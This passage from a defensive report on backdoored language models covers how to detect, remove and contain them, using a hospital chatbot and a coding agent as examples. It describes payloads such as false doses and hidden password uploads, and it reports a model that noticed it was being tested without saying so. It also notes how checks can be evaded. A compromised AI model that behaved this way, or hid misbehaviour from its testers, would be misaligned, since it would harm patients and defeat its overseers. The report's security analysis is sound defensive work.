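A higher temperature $T$ brings the token probabilities closer together, so the model outputs unlikely tokens more often. A hidden payload can then appear even without its trigger. At a temperature of 2, the six poisoned models made the hidden upload in 2.1% to 4.1% of requests with earlier dates, compared with at most 0.6% at a temperature of 0. Models fine-tuned only on clean data never made the upload in 12,000 high-temperature attempts.

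Anyone with the weights can run this test, but the researchers knew which command to search for. A real tester would need a way to recognise unknown harmful calls. The monitor's classifier could do this in principle, but it wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls, which would obscure a signal of 2% to 4%. The monitor's judge might reduce the false alarms enough, though Pallakonda and colleagues have not tested the combination.

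Another method compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the difference. For any value $v$, let $F(v)$ be the share of weights that are at most $v$ in the original and $F'(v)$ the share in the fine-tuned model. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_v |F(v) - F'(v)|.$$

All fine-tuning changes the weights, so a tester has to know how large a gap to expect from clean training. In the 4-billion-parameter models, the largest gap was 0.0067 after poisoned fine-tuning and 0.0030 after clean fine-tuning. In the 8-billion-parameter models, the gaps were 0.0410 and 0.0280. The gap in the clean larger model was about four times the gap in the poisoned smaller one, so no single threshold would have separated clean models from poisoned ones at both sizes.

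To find the right comparison, the tester must train a clean model with the same method and the same data minus the poison. A model hub such as Hugging Face might be able to do this if the publisher disclosed its training method honestly, but a malicious publisher has a strong incentive to hide or misstate it.

The last method, comparing scores on benchmarks for safety and factual accuracy, failed. On one test of truthfulness, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of the clean fine-tuned one. On a test that includes unsafe requests, the poisoned models scored higher than the clean ones. Pallakonda and colleagues explain that benchmarks measure average behaviour, but the backdoor changes behaviour only when the trigger is present. As a better test, they suggest varying the date, the tools and the rest of the model's context, and testing more closely wherever its behaviour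 begins to change.

### Reading a model's internal signals

A model may show internal signs of a backdoor before it produces any output. As the model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate whether something is true of the text or of what the model is about to do.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers built probes for the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. They needed no examples of the trigger or the payload. They asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and recorded the activations for each. If the average activations are $\bar{h}_{\text{yes}}$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{no}}$, a probe of this kind gives a new prompt with activations $h$ the score

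$$(\bar{h}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no}}) \cdot h.$$

A higher score means the activations lie further in the "yes" direction. The probes separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that wouldn't with an AUROC above 99%, which means a randomly chosen triggering prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen non-triggering one more than 99% of the time.

The result held for several models and triggers and for two payloads, insecure code and insults. But researchers had trained these models to switch between two very different behaviours, which may have made the switch unusually easy to detect. A backdoor that makes a model slightly favour one supplement might leave a fainter signal. The probe also reacts only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking it beforehand.

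A signal inside a model can reveal a backdoor's trigger without causing the backdoor's behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with a harmless backdoor that made them switch from English to French or German. The researchers broke the models' activations down into simpler components called features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some could cause it without the trigger.

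Newer tools try to translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a set of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. A close reconstruction means that the description contains much of the information in the activations. AI agents with this tool did better than other agents at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and they could succeed without access to its training data. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed signs that the model had detected that it was being tested, though its output did not mention this. A compromised model could detect tests in the same way and misbehave only outside them.

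In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This also matters for detecting backdoored agents, which have sometimes acknowledged the trigger in their written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated activations, but Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

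### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in advance. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves this for certain kinds of model. Its simplest construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check to a classifier. If the fine details of an input contain a valid signature, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves normally.

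A tester who can only submit inputs and read the outputs would have to forge a signature to find one that activates the backdoor. Let $D$ be any efficient test of this kind, with an output of 1 meaning "backdoored". The theorem states that

$$\left|\Pr[D^{f} = 1] - \Pr[D^{f'} = 1]\right| \le \text{negl}(\lambda),$$

where $D^{f}$ is the test applied to the clean model and $D^{f'}$ the same test applied to the altered one. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the cryptography, and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $\lambda$. In other words, the test flags both models almost equally often. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

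Someone with the weights might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues proved a second theorem, in which the backdoor can't be detected even by a tester who sees the whole network and its training data. The theorem covers simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers, and the attacker hides the backdoor in the choice of those numbers. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a particular problem, finding a hidden direction in noisy data.

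These theorems show that an attacker can build undetectable backdoors under certain conditions, but not that ordinary poisoning produces them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found most of the backdoors they looked for. The second theorem also applies to much simpler networks than the transformers behind chatbots.

The signature backdoor is also poorly suited to many attacks on users, because a patient can't supply a valid signature by accident. The attacker has to deliver it, for example in an email that the model reads. If the trigger is instead the name of a drug, the hospital can ask the model about each drug its patients take. Even a backdoor that nobody can find in advance has to produce a payload, and a monitor can still catch that payload if it is a tool call.

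### Removing a backdoor

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, as *Sleeper Agents* showed, but some specialised methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points to targeted latent adversarial training. Developers change the model's activations to cause bad behaviour, rather than searching for prompts that cause it, and then train the model to resist those changes. In the models tested, this removed backdoors more effectively even though the developers didn't know the trigger.

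Other methods target the backdoor's internal mechanism. In *LLM Forensics*, the researchers suppressed the French and German backdoors by removing particular features, but they found those features using triggers they already knew. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* is aimed at the harder case of an unknown trigger. The defender plants a backdoor they understand and uses it to remove the attacker's, on the basis that the two share internal mechanisms.

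The hospital would have trouble confirming that any repair method had worked. If it doesn't know the trigger, harmless answers after the repair are no more informative than they were before. Repair can also damage the model. CROW, for example, lowered general test scores. If the hospital can get a similar model from a publisher it has better reason to trust, replacing the suspect model is probably safer than repairing it.

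### Who can run each test

| Test | Publisher | Model hub | Operator | User of a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only a few |
| Trigger scanner | Yes | Yes | With the model's files | No |
| High-temperature test | Yes | Yes | With the model's files | No |
| Weight comparison | Yes | If it can repeat the training without the poison | Rarely | No |
| Activation probe during use | On its own service | No | With the model's files | No |
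| Tool-call monitor | On its own service | No | Yes | No |

The publisher can run the most tests, but users can't trust its results if it is the attacker. A hub is better placed to run the scanner because one scan could protect everyone who downloads that file, though it would have to scan repackaged copies separately. The hub could use a signature on the weights to check who published a file, but not whether the model was safe.

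If the hospital downloads its model, it can repeat the hub's scan and check that patients in the same batch can't affect each other's replies. If it rents a closed model over the internet, it can't examine the weights or activations, but it can still monitor tool calls as long as it runs the tools itself. The programmer with a coding agent on his own computer can use the same monitor.

The patient can ask the chatbot a few questions and compare its answers with another source. She can't run the other tests, and she can't find out whether anyone else has run them unless the hospital publishes its results.

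## What security controls and privacy protections prevent

Testing can miss a backdoor, so operators also need protections that work when nobody knows whether the model is compromised. Most of these come from ordinary computer security, which usually aims to keep intruders away from files and servers. But a compromised model is already inside the system and can do harm through answers and actions the operator has allowed.

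### File scans and safe formats

Pickle, a widely used model file format from the programming language Python, can carry malicious code. Safer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF hold only data. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face over one year and found Pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

An operator who needs such a file can load it with a program that permits only approved operations, or scan it first. But one restricted loader refused 51 of 252 harmless models, and PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706. Staff who get false alarms on a quarter of harmless models will probably start to ignore the alarms. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that also checks how a file uses each piece of code. It caught all 92 malicious models in their tests and wrongly flagged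 0.7% of the harmless ones.

Scanning a model file for malicious code can prevent that code from stealing patients' records from the computer that loads the file, but even a file that contains only data can have a backdoor in the model's weights.

### Signatures, hashes and provenance

A digital signature ties a file's hash, a kind of checksum, to an identity. *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how Sigstore, an open-source signing project, signs models. The publisher's training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log. Anyone who downloads the model can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. The publisher can also watch the log for models that an insider has released in its name.

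This protects the hospital from an attacker who swaps the file after the publisher has signed it. Like a checksum, it doesn't cover changes made before publication. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that NCSC New Zealand issued with security agencies from several other countries, warns of this limit.

The signature also has to cover the whole release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights. An attacker can then alter the template that arranges a conversation before it reaches the model, and the signature on the weights remains valid.

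Signing doesn't prevent backdoors in repackaged, quantized copies, because a dishonest converter can validly sign the altered file (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*). To catch this, someone has to repeat the conversion from the original weights and compare the hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories, and none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, such as the compiler settings.

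The problem is mostly missing records. In four repositories, the published details weren't enough to reproduce any of the main quantized files. After Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. Accepting a near match would be risky. They estimate that changes scattered evenly over up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for harmless rounding differences, and the backdoors in *TrojanMaxxing*, though in different models, changed at most 0.023%. Even an exact match shows only that the conversion wasn't tampered with, and it can still preserve a backdoor in the original weights.

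Provenance records list the data and steps that produced a model. RAND says weak provenance controls have made tampering easier. The records depend on the honesty of whoever keeps them, so they offer little protection against a malicious publisher. They are more useful after someone discovers an attack, because they can show which other models were trained on the same poisoned data and which hospitals to warn.

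### Sandboxes and network allow-lists

If the hospital's programmer runs his coding agent in an isolated sandbox that contains only the website's code, a backdoored agent that searches for his passwords won't find any. A network allow-list lets an agent contact only approved addresses, which should stop it from fetching an attacker's script or sending a carer's stored details to an unknown server. But network limits can be incomplete, so an operator shouldn't rely on them alone.

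An agent becomes harder to confine as it becomes more useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone must configure each new capability. It also says that any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

Confining the agent to a sandbox also doesn't stop it from planting flaws in the code it writes. The programmer runs the agent to get code to publish, so any flaw planted in that code will be published too.

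### Confidential computing and private inference

Encryption usually protects data in storage and in transit, but a server has to decrypt the data to work on it, and at that point an administrator or intruder may be able to read it. Confidential computing protects data during this stage too, using trusted execution environments, which are areas of memory that the hardware isolates even from the server's own operating system (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022, *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*). Private inference applies similar protection to AI services, so people can use a model on someone else's server without revealing their conversations to the operator.

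Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system of this kind for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac:

1. Apple's servers run only code that Apple has signed. They have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, so administrators have no ordinary way to read what a server is processing.
2. Apple puts a hash of each software release in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and publishes the software for researchers to inspect.
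3. The server's hardware signs a statement of which software it is running. This step is called attestation.
4. The user's device compares the statement with the public log. If they match, it encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. The equipment that routes the request has no key.
5. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

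Apple, as the operator, can no longer see the question, the answer or the personal data sent with them. It still receives a few performance figures and the information needed for routing, such as which model the request requires.

Apple also wants to stop an attacker who controls one server from targeting a particular person. The routing information leaves out the user's identity, another company's relay hides the device's internet address, and the device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. The attacker may therefore see some people's data but can't choose whose. In an invented example, an attacker controls one of 1,000 servers, and each request goes to a random group of ten. The compromised server then has a 1% chance of being able to read any one request, and about a 63% chance of being able to read at least one of the 100 requests a person sends.

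In 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which use NVIDIA and Intel chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, parts that could leak user data must be attested using at least two independent vendors, so one compromised vendor would not be enough to deceive users. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview. An outside auditor had validated the design of Google's own system, Private AI Compute, by its first release, but Google left deeper independent verification for later.

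The security company Trail of Bits argued in *PCC* (2024) that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing from users' requests when a model only answers them, but not if Apple trains models on them, because training stores information in the weights.

### Why the expected model may still be harmful

If attestation covers the model as well as the software, it confirms that

$$H(\text{model on the server}) = H(\text{published model}),$$

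where $H$ is the hash. If the publisher released a backdoored model $f'$, both sides are $H(f')$ and the check succeeds. Other kinds of signed evidence have similar limits. *AEX* (2026), which proposes a way to sign the link between a request and a model's output, states that the signature doesn't prove that the output is true or that the service uses no hidden prompts.

Secure hardware can hide an attack on the people whose data it protects. *Citadel* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses such hardware to let several hospitals train a company's model on their records, without the hospitals seeing the model or the company seeing the records. The paper acknowledges that the company "might theoretically engineer the model to preserve information from input data", and in 2024 Feng and Tramèr built models that did this.

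Zhang and colleagues suggested two remedies. The first is to move the trained model directly into another protected environment, so that the model's owner never sees the weights. This would block Feng and Tramèr's main method, which needs the weights, but not later attacks that need only the model's answers. The second is to have a neutral third party verify that nobody has designed the model to retain data, which depends on tests that can detect such a design.

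*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to link an auditor's test results to the exact weights a server is running, so users would know that the operator hadn't swapped the tested model for another. But attesting benchmark scores would not have exposed the SilentCall backdoor, because benchmarks failed to detect it.

Apple's defence against targeting stops an attacker from directing a chosen person's requests to a compromised server, but it doesn't protect against a backdoored model either. Every server runs the same weights, so the victim's own words can activate the payload wherever her request goes.

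### One request from input to output

Suppose the hospital runs its chatbot on a system like Apple's, using a model that the publisher has backdoored. The model file passed the scan because it contains no program code, and its signature is valid because the publisher signed the backdoored weights. A patient gives the name of her new painkiller, which triggers the backdoor, and asks how much she can take and whether she can move Thursday's appointment to next week.

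Her phone checks the server's attestation, finds the expected model and encrypts the request so that nobody can read it on the way. Inside the protected memory, the model recommends twice the safe dose and makes a tool call that postpones her appointment by three months. The allow-list permits this call because the chatbot needs the appointment system to do its job. The server encrypts the answer, sends it only to her phone and deletes its copy.

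All these protections worked as designed, and no intruder broke into the server. The chatbot harmed the patient by answering questions about medicines and changing appointments, both of which the hospital had authorised it to do. To prevent this, the hospital has to limit what the model is allowed to do or check its output before it takes effect.

### Least privilege for each user and task

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs, but agents often have much more. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the task requires them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a common access token for code repositories that lets an agent use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access.

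*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several levels at which an operator can set limits. The hospital could decide which tools the chatbot has and when it may use them. It could restrict each call to the logged-in patient's records and return only the date and clinic, not her medical notes. If the chatbot passes work to another agent, that agent should get only the access its part of the task needs.

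Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much exposure such limits remove. He gave each of 15 permissions a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3 according to its risk, for a total of 31. The share of exposure removed is

$$1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the permissions granted}}{31}.$$

Limiting a task to one high-risk and one low-risk permission cuts its exposure from 31 points to 4, a reduction of 87%. In tests on tasks from an invented company, limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9% of the exposure. Adding a model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

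However, 21% of tasks then lacked at least one necessary permission, more than double the 10% limit Noyan had set for practical use. The 84.4% includes those mistaken refusals, and it measures access removed, not attacks prevented. An attacker who can influence a task's description may get the predictor to grant too many permissions.

In the patient's case, these limits would keep the chatbot out of other people's records. They wouldn't necessarily stop it from moving her appointment to the wrong date, because it has to be allowed to change the date. A tighter design would have her pick a slot from a list on her screen and have the appointment system accept only that slot, so the model wouldn't choose the date.

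### Human approval and the effect of habit

The harness can also ask the user to approve each action before it runs. This works best when the user can easily tell whether an action is right. If the patient's screen showed that her appointment was about to move by three months, she would probably refuse. The harness has to write the approval request from the actual tool call, since a compromised model could describe the call falsely.

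People who get many permission requests tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

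Anthropic was arguing for using its automated reviewer by default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the hospital's programmer would. But many attacks would get through even if the refusal rate were several times higher. At a refusal rate of 13.6%, a hidden upload of passwords gets past the user 86% of the time on the first attempt.

Unclear approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative, often because it showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files.

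People did better with plain descriptions and fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who approved every action separately blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. This isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's result, because some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless and the participants had a different task.

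Setting rules in advance gave less protection. Another group in Yan's study chose which actions, such as spending money or deleting files, the assistant could always take, could never take or had to ask about first. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about.

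One response is to ask people for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that a person should review only high-impact or uncertain actions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans its agent presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people may pay more attention to bigger decisions. But a compromised agent can leave the malicious step out of its plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers still catch them, which would at least let the hospital detect when reviewers are approving output without really checking it.

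Approval does nothing about the patient's painkiller, because a chatbot doesn't ask permission to give an answer.

### Limits on memory and retained data

A compromised assistant can leak only the data it can access. If it has stored only two facts about a carer, an attack like Back-Reveal can get at most those two facts and whatever she says in the current conversation. Storing less therefore reduces the damage even if nobody finds the backdoor, though she will have to repeat herself more often.

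Retained conversations can also leak if someone steals them from the server or if a model is later trained on them. NCSC New Zealand warns that large stores of personal data make AI systems attractive targets, and suggests contracts that restrict a supplier's use of customer data for training. If the hospital trains a model on conversations, differential privacy can limit what the model reveals about any one of them.

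Deleting all records can also harm users. If the hospital keeps no record of the chatbot's answers, it can't find other patients who received the same wrong dose. NCSC New Zealand also recommends watching inputs and outputs for oddities that may indicate a backdoor, which is difficult for an operator who can't see the conversations. The hospital could run an automatic check inside the protected area and leave the transcript on the patient's phone. She would then have evidence if the advice harmed her, without the hospital storing more medical conversations.

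### Independent checks on code and advice

Checking the model's answer can protect the patient from the false dose. The hospital could compare every dose with a pharmacy database before the answer appears on her screen, or send unusual doses to a pharmacist. The check has to account for the patient's health and use information that the model can't alter.

For code, the hospital can use the methods that NCSC New Zealand recommends for AI software, which include scanning for malware and testing the program both before and while it runs. A scanner alone may miss a flaw planted by an attack like CodeBreaker. Testers can also run the website and try to open its administrator page without a password, which checks the behaviour whatever the code looks like, but they will find only the kinds of flaw they try to exploit.

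A second model can also review the first one's work. Anthropic's automated reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve something dangerous. The second model also should not be derived from the same model as the first. If three independent models each have a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised is one in a million. But models fine-tuned from the same tampered model may all carry the same backdoor, so their agreement is only weak evidence that an action is safe.

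The hospital can check for slanted advice by comparing answers from unrelated models, but it would need to compare them on many questions, because a single difference in emphasis could easily be due to chance.

### Which harms each protection stops

The table assumes that the backdoor is in the model before the hospital receives it, except where it says otherwise.

| Protection | What it assumes | Leaked private data | Harmful actions | Unsafe code or false advice | Slanted answers |
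|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File scans and safe formats | The danger is in program code | Stops theft by code in the file | Stops damage by code in the file | No | No |
| Signatures and hashes | The signed model was clean | Only if someone altered the model after signing | Only if altered after signing | Only if altered after signing | Only if altered after signing |
| Sandbox and allow-list | Valuable data and systems are out of reach | Blocks many routes to outside servers | Limits damage elsewhere | No | No |
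| Private inference | The attested software and model are benign | Hides conversations from the operator | No | No | No |
| Least privilege | The operator can predict what a task needs | Protects data the task doesn't need | Blocks actions the task doesn't need | No | No |
| Human approval | The person reads and understands the request | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Limits on stored data | The system really deletes the data | Protects what it no longer holds | No | No | No |
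| Independent checks | The check doesn't share the model's flaw | If they cover outgoing data | If they happen before the action | Often | Sometimes |

Combining protections helps less when they rely on the same assumption. Signatures and private inference both fail if the publisher signed a backdoored model, so using them together adds little protection against a malicious publisher. A pharmacist's check and a limit on whose records the chatbot can open don't depend on the publisher's honesty.

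## Setting priorities for a deployment

The hospital can't introduce every protection at once, so it needs a way to rank them. For each attack it fears, it can estimate a year's loss to users as

$$N \times q \times s \times \ell \times m.$$

As before, $N$ is the number of people or conversations the attack could reach, $q$ is the trigger's frequency and $s$ is the payload's success rate. The average loss per success, $\ell$, accounts for people who ignore a false answer or are not harmed by it. The share of attacks that the hospital's controls miss is $m$, which equals 1 if there are no controls. The value of a control is the amount by which it lowers the total.

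The ranking depends on whose losses $\ell$ includes. If the hospital counted only damage to its servers, a false dose would have a loss of zero, because no machine stops working and no file changes. The hospital would then rank file scans, signatures and intrusion alarms first and leave out dose checks. If $\ell$ includes the patient's injury, the dose check can rank first.

It can also be unclear which department should handle a harm to users. Microsoft's 2019 guidance by Marshall and colleagues classed membership inference as a privacy issue and left the response to privacy staff. A false dose is neither a break-in nor a leak, so the hospital has to decide in advance who will handle one.

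### Three worked deployments

The table applies the estimate to three deployments. All the numbers are invented, and each row assumes that the model is compromised and carries only that row's payload.

As in the earlier example, the chatbot gives 190 false doses in 100,000 conversations a year, and two in every 100 of those doses cause a serious injury. The hospital values each injury at $200,000, so the average loss per false dose is $4,000. The coding agent runs on one programmer's laptop and is triggered by a date. The shared service handles 10 million conversations a year for many organisations, mostly to translate and summarise letters. Its attacker sends 100,000 requests containing the trigger, and each returns a copy of a stranger's reply.

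| Deployment and payload | Successes a year ($Nqs$) | Loss from each | Control | Share missed | Loss without control | Loss with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: false dose | 190 | $4,000 | Check every dose against a pharmacy database | 10% | $760,000 | $76,000 |
| Chatbot: patient's record sent out | 190 | $1,000 | Network allow-list | 10% | $190,000 | $19,000 |
| Coding agent: passwords uploaded | 1 | $1,000,000 | Sandbox without the passwords | 5% | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
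| Coding agent: flaw planted in the website | 0.3 | $1,000,000 | Security testing | 50% | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| Shared service: strangers' replies copied | 100,000 | $20 | Proof that users' requests can't mix | 5% | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Shared service: slanted recommendation | 950 | $50 | Comparison with unrelated models | 50% | $47,500 | $23,750 |

For the chatbot, the dose check prevents $684,000 of loss and the allow-list prevents $171,000. This ranking depends on how much the hospital thinks a leaked record costs a patient. At $5,000 a record instead of $1,000, the allow-list would prevent $855,000 and come first. An HIV clinic might well choose the higher figure.

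The programmer is the coding agent's only user, but most of the loss falls on other people because his passwords open the patients' database. One theft is enough to cause that loss, so repeated uploads make little difference. Keeping the passwords out of the agent's reach prevents $950,000 in losses. Asking the programmer to approve each command would prevent much less, about $136,000 if he refused dangerous commands as rarely as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did (13.6% of the time).

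In the shared service, the attacker supplies the trigger, so $q$ depends on how many requests the attacker can send, not on what users ask about. Limiting the attacker to 1,000 requests would cut the loss from $2 million to $20,000 even without the proof, but an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit. The proof comes first because it removes the route between users for the input sizes it covers. If the service also answered questions about medicines, with the chatbot's rates and losses, false doses would cost $76 million a year and the dose check would come first too.

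### How often tampering happens

To decide how much to spend, the hospital also has to multiply these losses by the chance that its model is compromised. If that chance were one in 1,000, another invented number, the dose check would prevent an average of only $684 a year in losses from tampering, which wouldn't pay for much of a pharmacist's time.

Nobody knows how often backdoored weights harm users. As of early December 2026, no confirmed case outside research appears to be public. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post by the security company AISLE, says that this kind of attack has already happened "in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers uploaded a model they had altered to give a false answer. Banerjee and Aarne use the same phrase about the DeepSeek R1 jailbreak, in which the user got what he wanted rather than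 being harmed.

The closest real attack became public in November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models. GGUF files are supposed to hold only data, but each includes a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation before the model reads it. The software that runs these models also ignores anything stored after the weights.

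The attacks on these five models did not require changing the weights. In two of them, the model file contained a program for controlling Windows computers, which an attacker had hidden after the weights. Days later, the attacker rewrote the template so that the model would begin every answer with a command that starts the program. In the other three, the template added a hidden instruction for agents to download and run a script.

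The "2400+ victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün notes that the number of people may be lower. The number harmed could be lower still. The two models with the hidden program account for 1,946 of the downloads, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that copies downloaded before 26 November lack the template that starts the program. The downloads were counted on 27 November, so most people with these models probably had an inactive copy. The other three models responded to a very common way of starting a question, so $q$ was high, but they could do damage only through an agent with permission to run commands.

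Five in 3.27 million is about 1.5 per million. The scan looked for malicious templates and hidden data and would have missed a backdoor learned in training, so this rate isn't an estimate of how many models have backdoored weights.

Another possible reason there are few cases is that attackers are waiting. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee argues that someone who wanted a secretly loyal model would hold back until models could, for example, pass the loyalty on to their successors, since acting earlier risks discovery for little gain. This is a good reason not to be reassured by the lack of known secret loyalties. The argument doesn't apply to a thief who wants passwords, because models can already steal them.

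### Prompt injection and ordinary errors

Attacks that don't tamper with the model are better documented. In June 2026, an attacker added configuration files to a Microsoft code repository. The files ran the attacker's code as soon as a developer opened the repository in an AI coding tool. According to StepSecurity, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories a few hours later. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that an earlier wave of the same campaign poisoned 32 software packages. The attackers had hijacked the publisher's credentials, so the malicious packages carried valid signatures. Feedbagel, a news aggregator, lists another attack in which a prompt injection in the title of a bug report led to about 4,000 compromised developer machines.

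This record supports spending on prompt injection and ordinary errors first. Whether that leaves users exposed to tampering depends on which controls the money buys. Suppose, as before, that even a clean chatbot gives a dangerous answer, here a wrong dose, in 0.5% of conversations. The dose check then prevents $1.8 million of loss a year from ordinary errors and protects against tampering at no extra cost. If there is also a 2% chance each year that a prompt injection makes the coding agent upload the passwords, the sandbox is worth $19,000 a year against injection. With a one in 1,000 chance that the model is compromised, it is also worth $950 a year against a backdoor.

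A trigger scan, by contrast, helps only if someone has planted a backdoor. At the same odds, a perfect scan would prevent $760 of loss a year from false doses, or $76 if the dose check were already in place. The chance of tampering could easily be a hundred times higher than this guess, in which case the scan might be worth its cost. But the dose check ranks above the scan at any probability, so the hospital can choose it without knowing how common tampering is.

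Some defenses against the other threats do nothing about tampering. A filter that removes suspicious instructions from emails can stop an injection, but it has no effect on a backdoor triggered by the name of a drug. Repeating questions and spot-checking answers also work less well against a backdoor than against ordinary errors. To cover all three threats, a check has to examine every high-risk answer or action, and it can't rely on the model it is checking.

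### When protections conflict

A monitor has to process conversations to protect users, and the records it creates can leak. The hospital can estimate the expected loss from a leak in the same way. Suppose it keeps all 100,000 conversations for review, there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals them, and each stolen conversation costs a patient $100. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If an automatic check deletes everything except the 1,000 conversations it flags, the expected loss falls to $1,000.

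However, the hospital then can't find the patients whose false doses got past the check. It could instead delete the conversation but keep a short record of each piece of dosing advice, with the patient's identifier, the drug and the dose. This record is still sensitive, because a drug name can reveal a diagnosis, but it contains much less than a transcript and is enough for the hospital to warn the affected patients.

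Private inference makes this harder because it hides misuse and malfunction from the operator. If 190 patients receive the same wrong dose recommendation, each sees only one plausible answer, and the hospital cannot see any of the answers. The hospital also cannot see when a stranger sends the same trigger thousands of times to collect other people's replies.

As a middle ground, the protected servers could release only totals, such as the number of answers the dose check blocked for each drug, with random noise added so that nobody can infer a single patient's question. A jump from five blocked answers to 190 would stand out. The noise would hide an attack on one chosen patient, so she would depend on the dose check itself and on any transcript her phone keeps.

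Keeping a model's weights secret protects the developer against theft but makes it harder for outsiders to look for tampering. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing defences, notes that a defender's ability to detect a backdoor depends on their access. Its tests assume that the defender has the weights but not the training data. A hospital that rents a closed model has neither. Publishing the weights would let anyone examine them, but it would also let anyone alter them and release a convincing copy.

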